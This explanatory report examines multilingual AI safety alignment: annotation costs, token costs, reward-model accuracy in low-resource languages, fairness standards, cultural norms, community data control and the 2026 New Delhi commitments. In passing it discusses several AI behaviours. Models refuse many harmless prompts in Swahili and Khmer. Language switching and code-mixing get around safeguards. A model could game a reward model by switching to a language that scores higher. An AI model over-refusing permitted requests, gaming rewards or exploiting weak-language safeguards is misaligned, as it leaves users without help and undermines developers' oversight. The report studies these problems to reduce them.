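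The raters will often disagree. Galatolo and Beloucif cite an agreement rate of about 63% for HH-RLHF, a widely used English preference dataset from Anthropic. At that rate, a third rater would have to settle about 1,850 of the 5,000 pairs. The table adds this and other tasks to the budget. All the inputs except the disagreement rate are assumptions.

| Task | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
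| Writing prompts | 5,000 prompts, 6 minutes each | 500 | $7,500 |
| Preference labels | Two raters, 6 minutes per pair | 1,000 | $15,000 |
| Settling disagreements | A third rater for 37% of pairs | 185 | $2,775 |
| Expert review | 500 pairs, 12 minutes each, $30 an hour | 100 | $3,000 |
| Evaluation | 1,000 answers, 3 minutes each | 50 | $750 |
| Total | | 1,835 | $29,025 |

The total for 100 languages is $2.9 million, of which preference labels make up only about half. Computing adds little at this scale if the developer trains an adapter for a small model, but much more if they fully retrain a large one.

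Dropping the second rater would save $7,500 but make the labels less reliable. If each rater independently picks the better answer with probability p, the two agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 63% implies that p is about 0.75, so a single rater would be wrong about a quarter of the time. When the two agree, they are right about 90% of the time. (This assumes that every pair has a better answer, which isn't always true of preferences.)

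Developers have to repeat the evaluation for each new model. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, because a failure may come from the model or from the filters around it. In the illustrative budget, doing both in 100 languages would cost $150,000 per release. Developers can reuse the prompts, but the preference labels go out of date sooner because they compare answers from an older model, and a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

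Real datasets vary greatly in size. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) compares the training data of several models that judge answers. Nvidia's multilingual Nemotron model used about 40,500 examples in 13 languages, or roughly 3,100 per language. M-Prometheus used 480,000 examples in six languages, or 80,000 per language. At the illustrative rate of $3 per pair, human labels for a dataset that large would cost $1.44 million, which may explain why M-Prometheus relied on translated data.

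Anugraha and colleagues kept costs down by reusing public datasets. They started with more than 3 million examples in 125 languages and had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judge them. They kept an example only if the model judged it correctly in three combinations of prompt and reasoning language, and if the smaller GPT-OSS-20B couldn't do so consistently. From the remaining 441,199 examples, they chose 100,000 in 72 languages. Twenty native speakers then checked the quality of the data and the finished model's reasoning, but only in 12 languages.

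Labels and answers from models can also do harm if nobody checks them. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study that trained open models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered refusals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points, apparently because some refusals were ambiguous. Removing those examples reduced the problem.

### The extra cost of tokens

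Some languages also cost more to train on and use, because the same content takes more tokens. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from a sample of text and gives the most common strings their own tokens. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word may be a single token while its Amharic equivalent is split into several. Some tokenisers also break unfamiliar characters into bytes, and an Amharic character takes three bytes while an unaccented English letter takes one.

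*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that users of some non-Latin scripts pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and an average answer takes 500 tokens in English, a million answers would cost $5,000 in English and $28,000 in a language with the 5.6 ratio. Answers in that language would also take longer to generate, and a model's 8,000-token limit would hold only as much text as about 1,400 tokens of English.

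Training also takes more computation when the same text is split into more tokens. Most of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but attention compares tokens with each other, so in a standard model its computation grows with the square of that number. If a text has 5.6 times as many tokens, attention takes about 31 times as much computation.

The 5.6 figure is a maximum from 2023 and doesn't describe every current tokeniser. Developers can lower the ratio by giving a language more of the vocabulary, so they need to measure it for each model. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* (Schlaepfer, 2026) still describes this "token tax" as a barrier for low-resource languages and languages with complex word forms. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the tokeniser, so it can't remove the tax. A developer can add new tokens, but the model then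 needs more text in the language to learn what they mean.

### Finding raters, and replacing them

Higher pay doesn't increase the number of people who speak Kamba fluently, understand the labelling rules and are willing to read threats and abuse. If only two people qualify, each spends 500 hours on the 5,000 pairs, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. Psychological support, limits on daily exposure and the freedom to stop would make the work safer but the project slower and more expensive.

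Using language models as raters avoids these problems, but the models may not share the preferences of the people they replace. Galatolo and Beloucif tested five models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on English preference pairs. On HH-RLHF, none matched the dataset's labels meaningfully more often than guessing would (47.2% to 51.2%). The largest, Qwen3-14B, matched 89.9% of the labels in another dataset, Nectar, so its poor result on HH-RLHF doesn't reflect a general inability to compare answers.

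Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The average activations for preferred and rejected answers differed clearly in the pre-trained version of a small Llama model, but much less in the aligned version. They suggest that aligning a model to one set of preferences makes it worse at recognising others, which would make aligned models poor raters for communities that had little say in their training.

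Galatolo and Beloucif propose paying people to label up to 500 pairs and training a simple classifier on the model's activations, which then labels another 50,000 pairs. The human labels would cost $1,500 at the illustrative rate. On HH-RLHF, the classifier agreed with the human labels 57% to 62% of the time, close to the agreement between people. But the preference-tuning experiments used standard English datasets. For low-resource languages, they tested only whether a text could be classified as positive or negative from the model's activations. Accuracy was above 70% in most of the languages but only 58% to 60% in Amharic.

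### What a reward model at chance level does

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lucas and colleagues argue that the main problem comes from a bottleneck in pre-training and that better alignment data can't solve it. Their key evidence is that reward models are only 49% to 50% accurate in low-resource languages, which they believe makes alignment after pre-training "structurally ineffective" there.

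A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would get 50% right. The table shows what different accuracies mean for 1,000 pairs.

| Accuracy | Favours the better answer | Favours the worse answer | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | 900 | 100 | +800 |
| 63.3% | 633 | 367 | +266 |
| 49.4% | 494 | 506 | −12 |

A reward model that performs at chance level provides no useful guidance about which answer is better. Its scores still differ between answers, so reinforcement learning still changes the language model, and Lucas and colleagues aren't quite right to describe this as having no gradient to follow. Training may push the language model towards longer answers or certain phrases if those happen to raise the score, which can make it worse.

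The two lower accuracies in the table come from the 2024 experiment by Shen and colleagues, which is also the main source of the 49–50% figure. Their reward model was 63.3% accurate in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. An additional training technique raised these figures to 65.9% and 49.9%. The result comes from two versions of one reward model based on Llama 2, trained on machine-translated data and tested in five low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs independent replication, yet elsewhere they claim that reward models perform at chance in these languages "regardless of model scale".

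The dataset also makes the figure hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues trained the reward model on translations of HH-RLHF. People often disagree on HH-RLHF examples, and newer models can score no better than chance on them even in English, so a score of 49% doesn't prove that a model can't read the language. The gap between 63% and 49% is better evidence of a language problem, although poor translation could explain some of it.

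Even if the figure is accurate, it matters mainly for reinforcement learning, since SFT and DPO don't need a reward model. A weak reward model affects DPO only if developers use it to choose the preferred answers.

### Is pre-training the bottleneck?

Shen and colleagues found that the large gap between high- and low-resource languages appeared only after alignment. The gap persisted when they balanced the alignment data across languages, so they concluded that a shortage of alignment data couldn't be the cause and blamed pre-training instead.

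This explanation is plausible, but the direct test of it was weak. Shen and colleagues repeated their multilingual SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training. The harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2, and 55.0% in high-resource languages, compared with 57.4%. Both rates were 2.4 points lower with ALMA, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points.

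Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, the classifiers were 82.8% accurate on Standard American English and 67.1% on the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect data raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the average gap to at most 0.2 percentage points. But for speakers of six dialects, the classifiers still missed harmful content 5.6 to 6.4 points more often.

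Lucas and colleagues treat this remaining difference as support for the bottleneck. But fine-tuning removed nearly all of the average gap, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it's ineffective. They also explain the difference inconsistently, attributing it to dialects being underrepresented in pre-training while arguing that the experiment isolates the alignment objective as its source. English dialects share far more vocabulary and grammar with standard English than Igbo does, so the result doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work in Igbo.

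Research on Indian languages provides stronger evidence against a strict bottleneck. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B a safe and an unsafe answer to a question about hotwiring cars. The model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi. In Bodo, a low-resource language of northeastern India, it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one. Across many such pairs, the scores of safe and unsafe Bodo answers overlapped heavily.

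Ghosal and colleagues improved the scores without retraining the reward model. They trained a separate search model to find good and bad answers in related high-resource languages, such as Hindi, and placed these examples before the text to be scored. This improved accuracy by 12.81% in Bodo for a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B, and by 24.16% in Santali for one based on Llama-3.1-8B. The reward models must already have contained useful information about these languages that their scores didn't reflect without the examples. However, the search model needs some answers in the target language labelled as good or bad, and more accurate scores don't guarantee a better-aligned assistant.

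Lucas and colleagues also propose a remedy that fits their diagnosis poorly. They recommend adding small, purpose-built safety datasets during pre-training and don't think each language needs a proportional share of the general text. But if a model fails because it was trained on too little Hausa text, a small safety dataset is unlikely to teach it the language.

Some of the paper's citations are also unreliable. It credits Shen and colleagues with a finding about GPT-5, although they tested GPT-4, and it attributes another of their findings, a 2.4-point result for reinforcement learning, to Dang and colleagues. The evidence supports the more modest claim that weak pre-training limits what alignment can achieve but doesn't make fine-tuning useless. In the later 44-language experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B became safer in Hausa and Urdu, although neither language was in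 that experiment's training data.

### Newer reward models and their blind spot

Newer reward models do far better than chance on multilingual tests, but these tests cover few low-resource languages. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used Google Translate to translate an English test of chat, safety and reasoning into 23 languages, with people checking the translations and unsuitable items removed. Models that judge answers in words scored 3% lower on average than in English. Reward models that output only a score dropped by more than 8%, as did models trained with DPO. One Llama-based reward model scored 79.8% in Spanish but 64.0% in Hebrew.

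The next table gives Anugraha and colleagues' results as per cent accuracy on the English test, M-RewardBench, MM-Eval (18 languages) and IndoPref (Indonesian).

| Model | English | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| R3-14B, English training | 91.0 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| mR3-14B, 72 languages | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
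| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 79.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 48.2 |

Training in 72 languages gave mR3 only a one-to-two-point advantage over the English-trained R3 on the multilingual tests. Both models build on Qwen3-14B, which was already good at comparing answers in many languages. M-Prometheus scored near 50%, which is chance level, in Indonesian. Indonesian has plenty of digital text, so such scores can have causes other than a shortage of text.

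We can't learn much about Igbo or Kamba from these results. Lucas and colleagues accept that their hypothesis could be refuted if a reward model trained only on high-resource data did equally well in M-RewardBench's low-resource languages. But *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that none of the benchmark's languages is considered low-resource, which is why that project added Bengali and Kazakh to its own test.

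Accuracy on pairs also doesn't show whether scores are comparable across languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same answers in 23 languages, and languages with less text tended to get higher scores. When they accepted every answer above a fixed score, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 points between languages. One reward model was 93% accurate in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Flaws in the translations may have affected the scores, because the benchmark's creators used Google Translate, although Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work.

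Such a shift makes no difference when a reward model compares two answers in the same language. If every Ukrainian answer gets an extra c points, the difference is unchanged:

[r(x, y⁺) + c] − [r(x, y⁻) + c] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

If the model can choose its language, reinforcement learning could reward it for switching to one that gets extra points, as Zhou and colleagues warn. The extra points would also let more harmful answers through in the favoured language if a developer used a fixed score threshold to filter them.

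### Side effects and upkeep

Languages in a shared model use the same parameters, so improving one can make another worse. Lucas and colleagues cite research on this "curse of multilinguality", in which models trained on many languages do worse than models trained on one. Aakanksha and colleagues aligned a model in six languages with little loss of general performance, but in the larger experiment on 44 languages, mathematics performance fell and some models refused more harmless requests.

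The training method can affect whether fine-tuning reduces a model's general ability. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama 2's parameters on multilingual safety data, its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general ability, fell from 4.78 to 4.34. With a LoRA adapter, the score rose to 5.00, and the harmful rate in low-resource languages was almost the same (70.6%, against 70.0% without the adapter). Fine-tuning an aligned model on a new language can also weaken its earlier safety training, even when the new data is harmless.

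Giving each language its own adapter prevents training in one language from overwriting changes made for another, but it adds upkeep. A developer with 100 adapters has 100 variants to test, and correcting one doesn't fix the others. Each adapter is also fitted to one base model's weights, so the developer usually has to retrain it when that model is replaced.

The system must also identify the user's language to choose an adapter, which is difficult when people mix languages. Zhou and colleagues had this problem when they set a separate acceptance score for each language. They placed Hindi content inside English prompts, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the results as English. The acceptance rate rose from the intended 50% to 75%. Lemofouet and colleagues note that mixing languages is normal in many African communities, so a system that chose adapters with such a detector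 could make the same mistake with ordinary users.

### What regional and national projects have managed

Apertus shows that a publicly developed model can become safer in many languages, but its 44-language training data included about 409,000 safety examples. Paying people $15 an hour to write them, at six minutes each, would have cost about $614,000, not counting the 1.85 million general instructions. The project was feasible because models generated most of the safety data and people checked only a sample.

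Projects in Southeast Asia have kept costs down by training guard models instead of aligning a whole assistant. Singapore's LionGuard 2 is one example. SEALGuard, which Lemofouet and colleagues also review, is a guard for Southeast Asian languages that its developers trained through a LoRA adapter. They used 266,000 local and translated prompts in nine languages, and the guard blocked harmful prompts 48% more successfully than Meta's LlamaGuard. Such guards can cover local harms without a new base model.

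Other projects start with pre-training. The Tibetan Foundation Dataset, described in the same review, includes Tibetan text for every stage from pre-training to safety alignment. The Japanese developers of Llama-3.1-Swallow had 210 billion tokens of Japanese for further pre-training. Few low-resource languages have nearly that much digital text, so their speakers can't do this even with the same budget.

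## What would fair alignment across languages require?

Fair alignment requires a model to be both safe and useful in every language it supports, so a developer can't show this with unsafe-answer rates alone. Beyond that, people disagree about how much inequality is acceptable, whether the same rules should apply everywhere, and who should write them. In February 2026, leading AI companies promised to test their models in more languages, but not to reach any particular result.

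### Five standards

For each language, let U be the unsafe-answer rate, O the over-refusal rate and H the share of harmless prompts that get a correct, relevant answer in a language the user understands. The table defines five standards a developer could adopt.

| Standard | Condition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal unsafe-answer rates | U is the same in every language | The model can meet it by refusing more harmless prompts |
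| Equal over-refusal rates | O is the same in every language | It ignores unsafe answers and confused ones |
| Equal usefulness | H is the same in every language | The developer can meet it by making the best language worse |
| Minimum level | U and O stay below set limits, and H above one, in every language | Somebody has to choose the limits |
| Priority to the worst-served | Of the available options, choose the one with the best result in the worst-served language | A small gain there can outweigh a large gain elsewhere |

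Equal usefulness is stricter than equal over-refusal, because it also counts confused answers as failures.

"The same" has to mean "within some margin" because measured rates vary by chance. If a model's true unsafe-answer rate is 5% in two languages, the rates measured in separate tests of 200 prompts each will differ by three percentage points or more about one time in five.

The last two standards can also lead to different decisions. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 3% of harmful prompts in English, 8% in Thai and 20% in Wolof, and the developer can cut either the Thai rate to 2% or the Wolof rate to 15%, but not both. The Thai project lowers the average more and helps more people. Giving priority to the worst-served favours Wolof. A limit of 10% would rule out offering the model in Wolof after either project, but it wouldn't determine which project to choose.

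Lucas and colleagues want developers to report both resistance to attacks and false refusals for every language. They describe a double disadvantage, in which harmful content rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, while instruction-following drops by 20 percentage points. The safety gap is much smaller in many newer models.

### Closing one gap by opening another

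Imagine a model that gives every prompt a harm score and refuses any prompt that scores above a threshold t. Harmless prompts score 0 on average in both English and Khmer. Harmful prompts average 4 in English but only 2 in Khmer, because the model understands Khmer less well. If the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and μ is the average score of harmful prompts, the two error rates are:

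U = Φ(t − μ) and O = 1 − Φ(t)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Language and threshold | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| English, t = 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Khmer, t = 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Khmer, t = 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Khmer, t = 0 | 2.3% | 50.0% |

With the same threshold in both languages, Khmer speakers get far more unsafe answers. Training the model to refuse more readily in Khmer, which lowers the threshold to 0, closes that gap, but the model then refuses half of Khmer speakers' harmless questions. In the 44-language experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo similarly became safer on average but refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in Swahili.

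The standards require different thresholds. Equal unsafe-answer rates require t = 0, and equal over-refusal rates require t = 2. A limit of 20% on both errors allows t = 1, but no threshold meets a limit of 10% on both. The developer could equalise both rates by making the model worse at recognising harm in English, but this would help nobody. The developer can reduce both errors in Khmer at once only by making the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, either by improving its Khmer or by training it on harmful and harmless Khmer requests that look alike.

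The frequency of harmful requests matters too. If one Khmer prompt in 1,000 is harmful, lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 prevents about 48 unsafe answers in every 100,000 prompts but adds about 47,700 refusals of harmless prompts, or roughly 1,000 for each unsafe answer prevented. A developer might accept that many refusals to prevent an answer that helps somebody build a weapon, but surely not to prevent a rude joke. A single threshold for all kinds of harm is therefore hard to defend, even within one language.

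### One rule for everyone, or local rules?

These standards all assume that people agree about which answers are unsafe. The case for a universal definition is strongest for harms that don't depend on where the user lives, such as help making a nerve agent. A teenager in distress needs the same protection in every language. Universal rules are also easier for outsiders to check. If a company can defend any difference between languages as respect for local culture, they can't tell a deliberate exception from poor training.

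Those with the power to write local rules can also write them to serve their own interests. Lucas and colleagues report that at least 22 countries require automated content moderation, and warn that governments could exploit these systems for censorship. If a developer let each government define harm in its national language, the model might refuse to discuss corruption or election fraud.

But the people who write universal rules may not notice harms outside their own experience. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes a test covering 11 cultures and 11 subjects, including religion, migration and corruption. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard toxicity measures still gave answers that local annotators found insensitive or harmful. The researchers then fine-tuned models on preferences collected from annotators in their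 own cultural contexts. The fine-tuned models gave substantially fewer culturally harmful answers and often answered the questions better.

These results suggest that local judgements contain information that is not in generic toxicity scores. But the results come from the same research group's earlier work. The summary also gives no comparison with an equal amount of English preference data, so some of the improvement might have come from preference tuning of any kind.

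Much of the disagreement disappears if developers separate a principle from its application. "Don't help people degrade an ethnic group" can apply everywhere, even though only local speakers may know which proverbs degrade which group. The same is true of useful advice. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that tuberculosis is common in India, so a translated Western health test may omit questions that Indian users ask. Adding those questions doesn't require a different standard of medical accuracy.

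Some disputes remain because communities disagree on principle about blasphemy, sexuality and insults to a monarch. Better translation can't settle whether a model should write a joke about a prophet, for example. Developers who want local rules for such cases need a way to determine whose norms apply, and the user's language is the most obvious clue.

### Language is a poor guide to culture

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also reflect its speakers' values better. They asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying a group of random people about topics such as work, family and religion. The prompts didn't name a country. GPT-3.5 labelled each imagined reply as for or against, so a position supported by seven of ten imagined people scored 0.7.

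They compared these scores with real answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, using a rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the model ranks the topics by popularity in the same order as the real population. This measure does not detect errors that leave the order unchanged, so a model that underestimated support for every topic by 20 points would still score 1.

Among three Gemma models of different sizes, those with better language skills matched speakers' values better in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, this pattern was clear only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no clear relationship, and in Dutch the more capable models matched speakers' values less well. The highest correlations in the study were only about 0.4.

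How consistently a model answered the same question was a better predictor of its match with human survey responses than its language skills were. Repeated samples of the human survey data correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models were less consistent than that in every language, so some of the apparent foreign opinions in their answers may be noise.

Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the models matched American values better than local values. All six did in English, where "local" includes the other English-speaking countries. Five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Dutch and Danish should be the easiest cases, because each is spoken mainly in one country. But three models per company is a small sample, and the models are now old. Public opinion is also highly correlated (0.7 to 0.95) across most of the countries studied,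 which makes it hard to tell an American answer from a Danish one.

Newer tests show a similar pattern, although they measure knowledge rather than values. *MSQA* (2026) tests 21 leading models on 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups. Models that performed well in a language overall often had much weaker knowledge of its culture, and were often confident about unfamiliar cultural subjects. Letting them look up information helped only a little, and unevenly. *CultureScope* (2025), which covers Spanish and Chinese culture, also reports that extra reasoning didn't reliably make up for missing cultural knowledge.

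A developer who fine-tunes a model on Danish translations of English instructions might improve the model's Danish without improving its understanding of Denmark. Cultural alignment depends on where the data comes from as well as what language it is in.

### Whose opinions does alignment favour?

Alignment can also move a model's opinions towards those of particular countries. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from different stages of training, all based on Llama 2 or Mistral. It measured how closely each model's answer probabilities on 245 survey questions matched the distribution of people's answers in each of seven countries.

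They then subtracted each country's agreement score from that of the United States. In Llama 2, alignment widened the United States' lead over China from 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points and its lead over Jordan from 0.3 to 4.5. Nigeria started 2.5 points ahead of the United States and ended 3.5 points behind. Every base model had a higher agreement score for Nigeria than for the United States, and this order reversed in every aligned model. The differences for Germany, Australia and Brazil stayed roughly the same.

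We can't tell how much of the shift in Llama 2 came from preference tuning, because Meta didn't release the version trained with SFT alone. Ryan and colleagues also found that a reward model's preferences don't always carry over to the model it trains. They used the Starling reward model to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the language model trained with it didn't adopt this ranking and stayed close to other models built on Mistral. The researchers suggest that preference tuning has little effect on subjects missing from its prompts.

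This 2024 evidence is useful, but it doesn't describe every model since. Rystrøm and colleagues found less American bias in later OpenAI models in Danish, but a mixed pattern in other languages. Galatolo and Beloucif found that an aligned model distinguished the preferences of people in many countries less clearly than its unaligned version did. Developers should therefore check whose opinions a model reflects after each stage of training, and publish who supplied the preferences.

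### Hard cases for local norms

**Norms that conflict with human rights.** Suppose most people in a country think that a wife should obey her husband, and a woman asks in the national language how to leave a violent marriage. A model that followed majority opinion would fail her. A better model could adapt its answer to the country by explaining the local law, warning her about risks and suggesting a safe way to contact a support group. It shouldn't help her husband find her, whatever the majority thinks.

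Survey data can describe what people believe, but it can't establish that a model should act on those beliefs. Ryan and colleagues warn against using their opinion datasets for training. A minimum set of rights would protect dissenters within a community, but someone has to decide which rights to include. Critics can reasonably object if a few American companies make that decision alone.

Portugal and Brazil have noticeably different values, so a single set of Portuguese norms would suit one of them poorly. English has the same problem. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. Before alignment, the models guessed about equally badly for all three groups. Supervised fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian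 English. Across the models, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

This change looks better under some of the five fairness standards than others. It left all three groups better off, so it looks good under a standard that sets a minimum level or gives priority to the worst-served. But it made usefulness less equal, a problem that measuring only "English" would have hidden.

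People who speak the same language can have different cultures and interests. Filipino data written mainly by the majority could reproduce prejudice against the Badjao, an Indigenous group mentioned in one of the prompts collected by Aakanksha and colleagues. Hiring more Filipino speakers wouldn't fix that unless some of them were Badjao. Developers could ask annotators which communities they belong to and report disagreements instead of averaging them, but in a very small community this could identify individual annotators.

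**Users who switch languages.** If a model has weaker rules in one language, anybody who can use a translator can take advantage of them. Suppose a dangerous request gets an unsafe answer with probability 2% in English, 2% in French and 20% in Lao, and that the attempts are independent. A user who tries all three succeeds with probability:

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 23%

When information is dangerous everywhere, most of the risk comes from the language in which the model's safeguards are weakest. That risk affects everyone, so if the language is Lao, people who don't speak Lao are also at risk. The developer therefore needs to apply the same strict rule to such information in every language.

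Many users in India mix Hindi and English within a sentence, which can weaken safeguards even when they aren't trying to evade them. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in which the unsafe-answer rate rose from about 9% in English to about 69% for paraphrases that mixed languages, and exceeded 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. A system that assigned norms by language would also have to decide whether a message mixing Hindi and English counts as Hindi or English.

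Where users live is often a better guide to the relevant laws and customs than the language they use. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who asks about tenancy probably needs an answer based on German law. Asking users where they live is less intrusive than tracking their location and more reliable than guessing from their language.

### Who should control the data?

Even data written by native speakers may serve purposes they didn't choose. Olofsson (2026) argues in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* that companies and governments confuse having data in a language with including the people who speak it. Communities often have little say over how outsiders collect, label and later use their language data. A company can therefore add a language and improve its benchmark scores without giving speakers of that language any influence over what counts as a good answer.

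Olofsson prefers the approach of Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers. Under its principles, communities decide which data represents them, keep ownership of it and determine how others use it. This could improve the data as well as the process, since people who live with a harm are more likely to recognise it. UbuntuGuard, the African safety benchmark, drew its test questions from 155 experts in six countries. Olofsson reports that its results show that English-centred tests overestimate how safe models are in other languages.

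The strongest objection to waiting for speakers to agree on the data is that people are already using these models. Before Kenya's 2022 election, an investigation by Global Witness and Foxglove found that Facebook had approved Swahili advertisements calling for ethnic violence. Olofsson uses this case to show what happens when companies build moderation around English. It also shows the danger of delay, because even an imperfect Swahili filter might have blocked some of those advertisements. A company that waited for a representative body of Swahili speakers across several countries to agree on the data would have left voters unprotected in the meantime.

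It is also hard to say who represents a community. A network of researchers may know a language's technical needs well, but the language's speakers didn't elect them. A government has a stronger legal claim to speak for its citizens, but it may want to silence some of them. A language spoken in several countries may have no representative body that most of its speakers would accept.

A developer can act now and still share control. It can immediately use transfer from English or translated prompts to protect against harms that nearly everyone recognises. Local speakers can then correct mistakes and decide contested cases, with a published date for the handover. Without a date, the temporary arrangement could easily become permanent, because a company that already has a working model has less reason to give up control.

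Control also depends on ordinary contract terms. A person can consent to the use of sentences she wrote, but not on behalf of everyone who speaks her language. Her consent also means little if she is told only that her sentences will be used "to improve AI". Ryan and colleagues note that better language skills can also assist surveillance, misinformation and targeted harassment, so contributors need to know whether a dataset may serve those purposes. They need to know before training starts, because deleting their examples from the dataset later doesn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them.

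Hourly pay compensates people for their time, but not for later uses of what they produce. In the earlier budget, labels for 5,000 preference pairs cost $15,000, and a company could reuse the pairs in many products at almost no extra cost. A contract could give contributors a share of later revenue, or give the community free access to the resulting model. Both are harder to administer than wages, particularly when thousands of people contribute a few sentences each.

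An open licence lets a local start-up use community-owned data for free, but a large foreign company can use it too, probably with more computing power. A restrictive licence gives the community something to bargain with but makes it harder for outside researchers to check the data or build on it. A community could allow free use for research and local public services and charge other commercial users, if it can afford to enforce the terms.

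### What companies and governments have promised

The most specific international promise about multilingual testing is in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of voluntary commitments that companies announced at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) names Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and Soket AI. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, also lists Amazon and Cohere.

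The companies made two commitments, one on data about how people use AI and the other on languages. They agreed to evaluate multilingual abilities "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts", but remain free to choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems. They also agreed to work with local organisations on evaluations for under-represented languages. In the text quoted in Mint's *AI Summit* (2026), they "aspire to improve AI performance" for users around the world.

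News reports differ on which languages the "subset" covers. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* describes it as a subset of under-represented languages, but The Indian Express and Mint mention such languages only in connection with the local partnerships. If the latter two are right, a company could keep that part of its promise by testing its model in Spanish, French and Hindi. It could also find a 20-point gap and leave it there without breaking the promise, because the commitment concerns testing and sets no level that a model must reach. The commitment therefore doesn't adopt any of the five fairness standards.

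Companies promised to publish statistics on AI use by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but press accounts give no deadline for the multilingual evaluations. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7.

In March, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) noted that the summit had created no means of enforcement. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* promises to track what companies and governments do about their summit commitments. It is unclear how much the signatories have tested since February. Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, but that was at the time of the summit, so it isn't evidence of later progress.

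Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the commitment as "clear, albeit nonbinding" but worried that companies might treat it as a formality. They want companies to publish detailed results, explain what they changed in response, and let independent researchers run evaluations without legal threats. They also want local experts to help design the tests. For example, Indian community health workers helped create a test suite called Samiksha, and told its developers which terms people use for health problems and how long they like answers to be.

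Governments promised less about languages. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the summit's main declaration as voluntary and non-binding, with endorsements from 91 countries and international organisations. Olofsson also reports that UNESCO's 2026 roadmap on multilingualism calls for communities to help govern language data.

Binding law has a similar gap. According to Olofsson, the EU's AI Act doesn't require high-risk systems to work equally well in all the languages of the people they serve, and neither South Korea's AI Basic Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty addresses the issue. She concludes that no major jurisdiction prohibits companies from deploying a high-risk system that is reliable in one language but not in another. This may be overstated, since general discrimination or product safety laws could cover some cases. But a regulator relying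 on those laws would first have to decide how large a difference between languages is unlawful.
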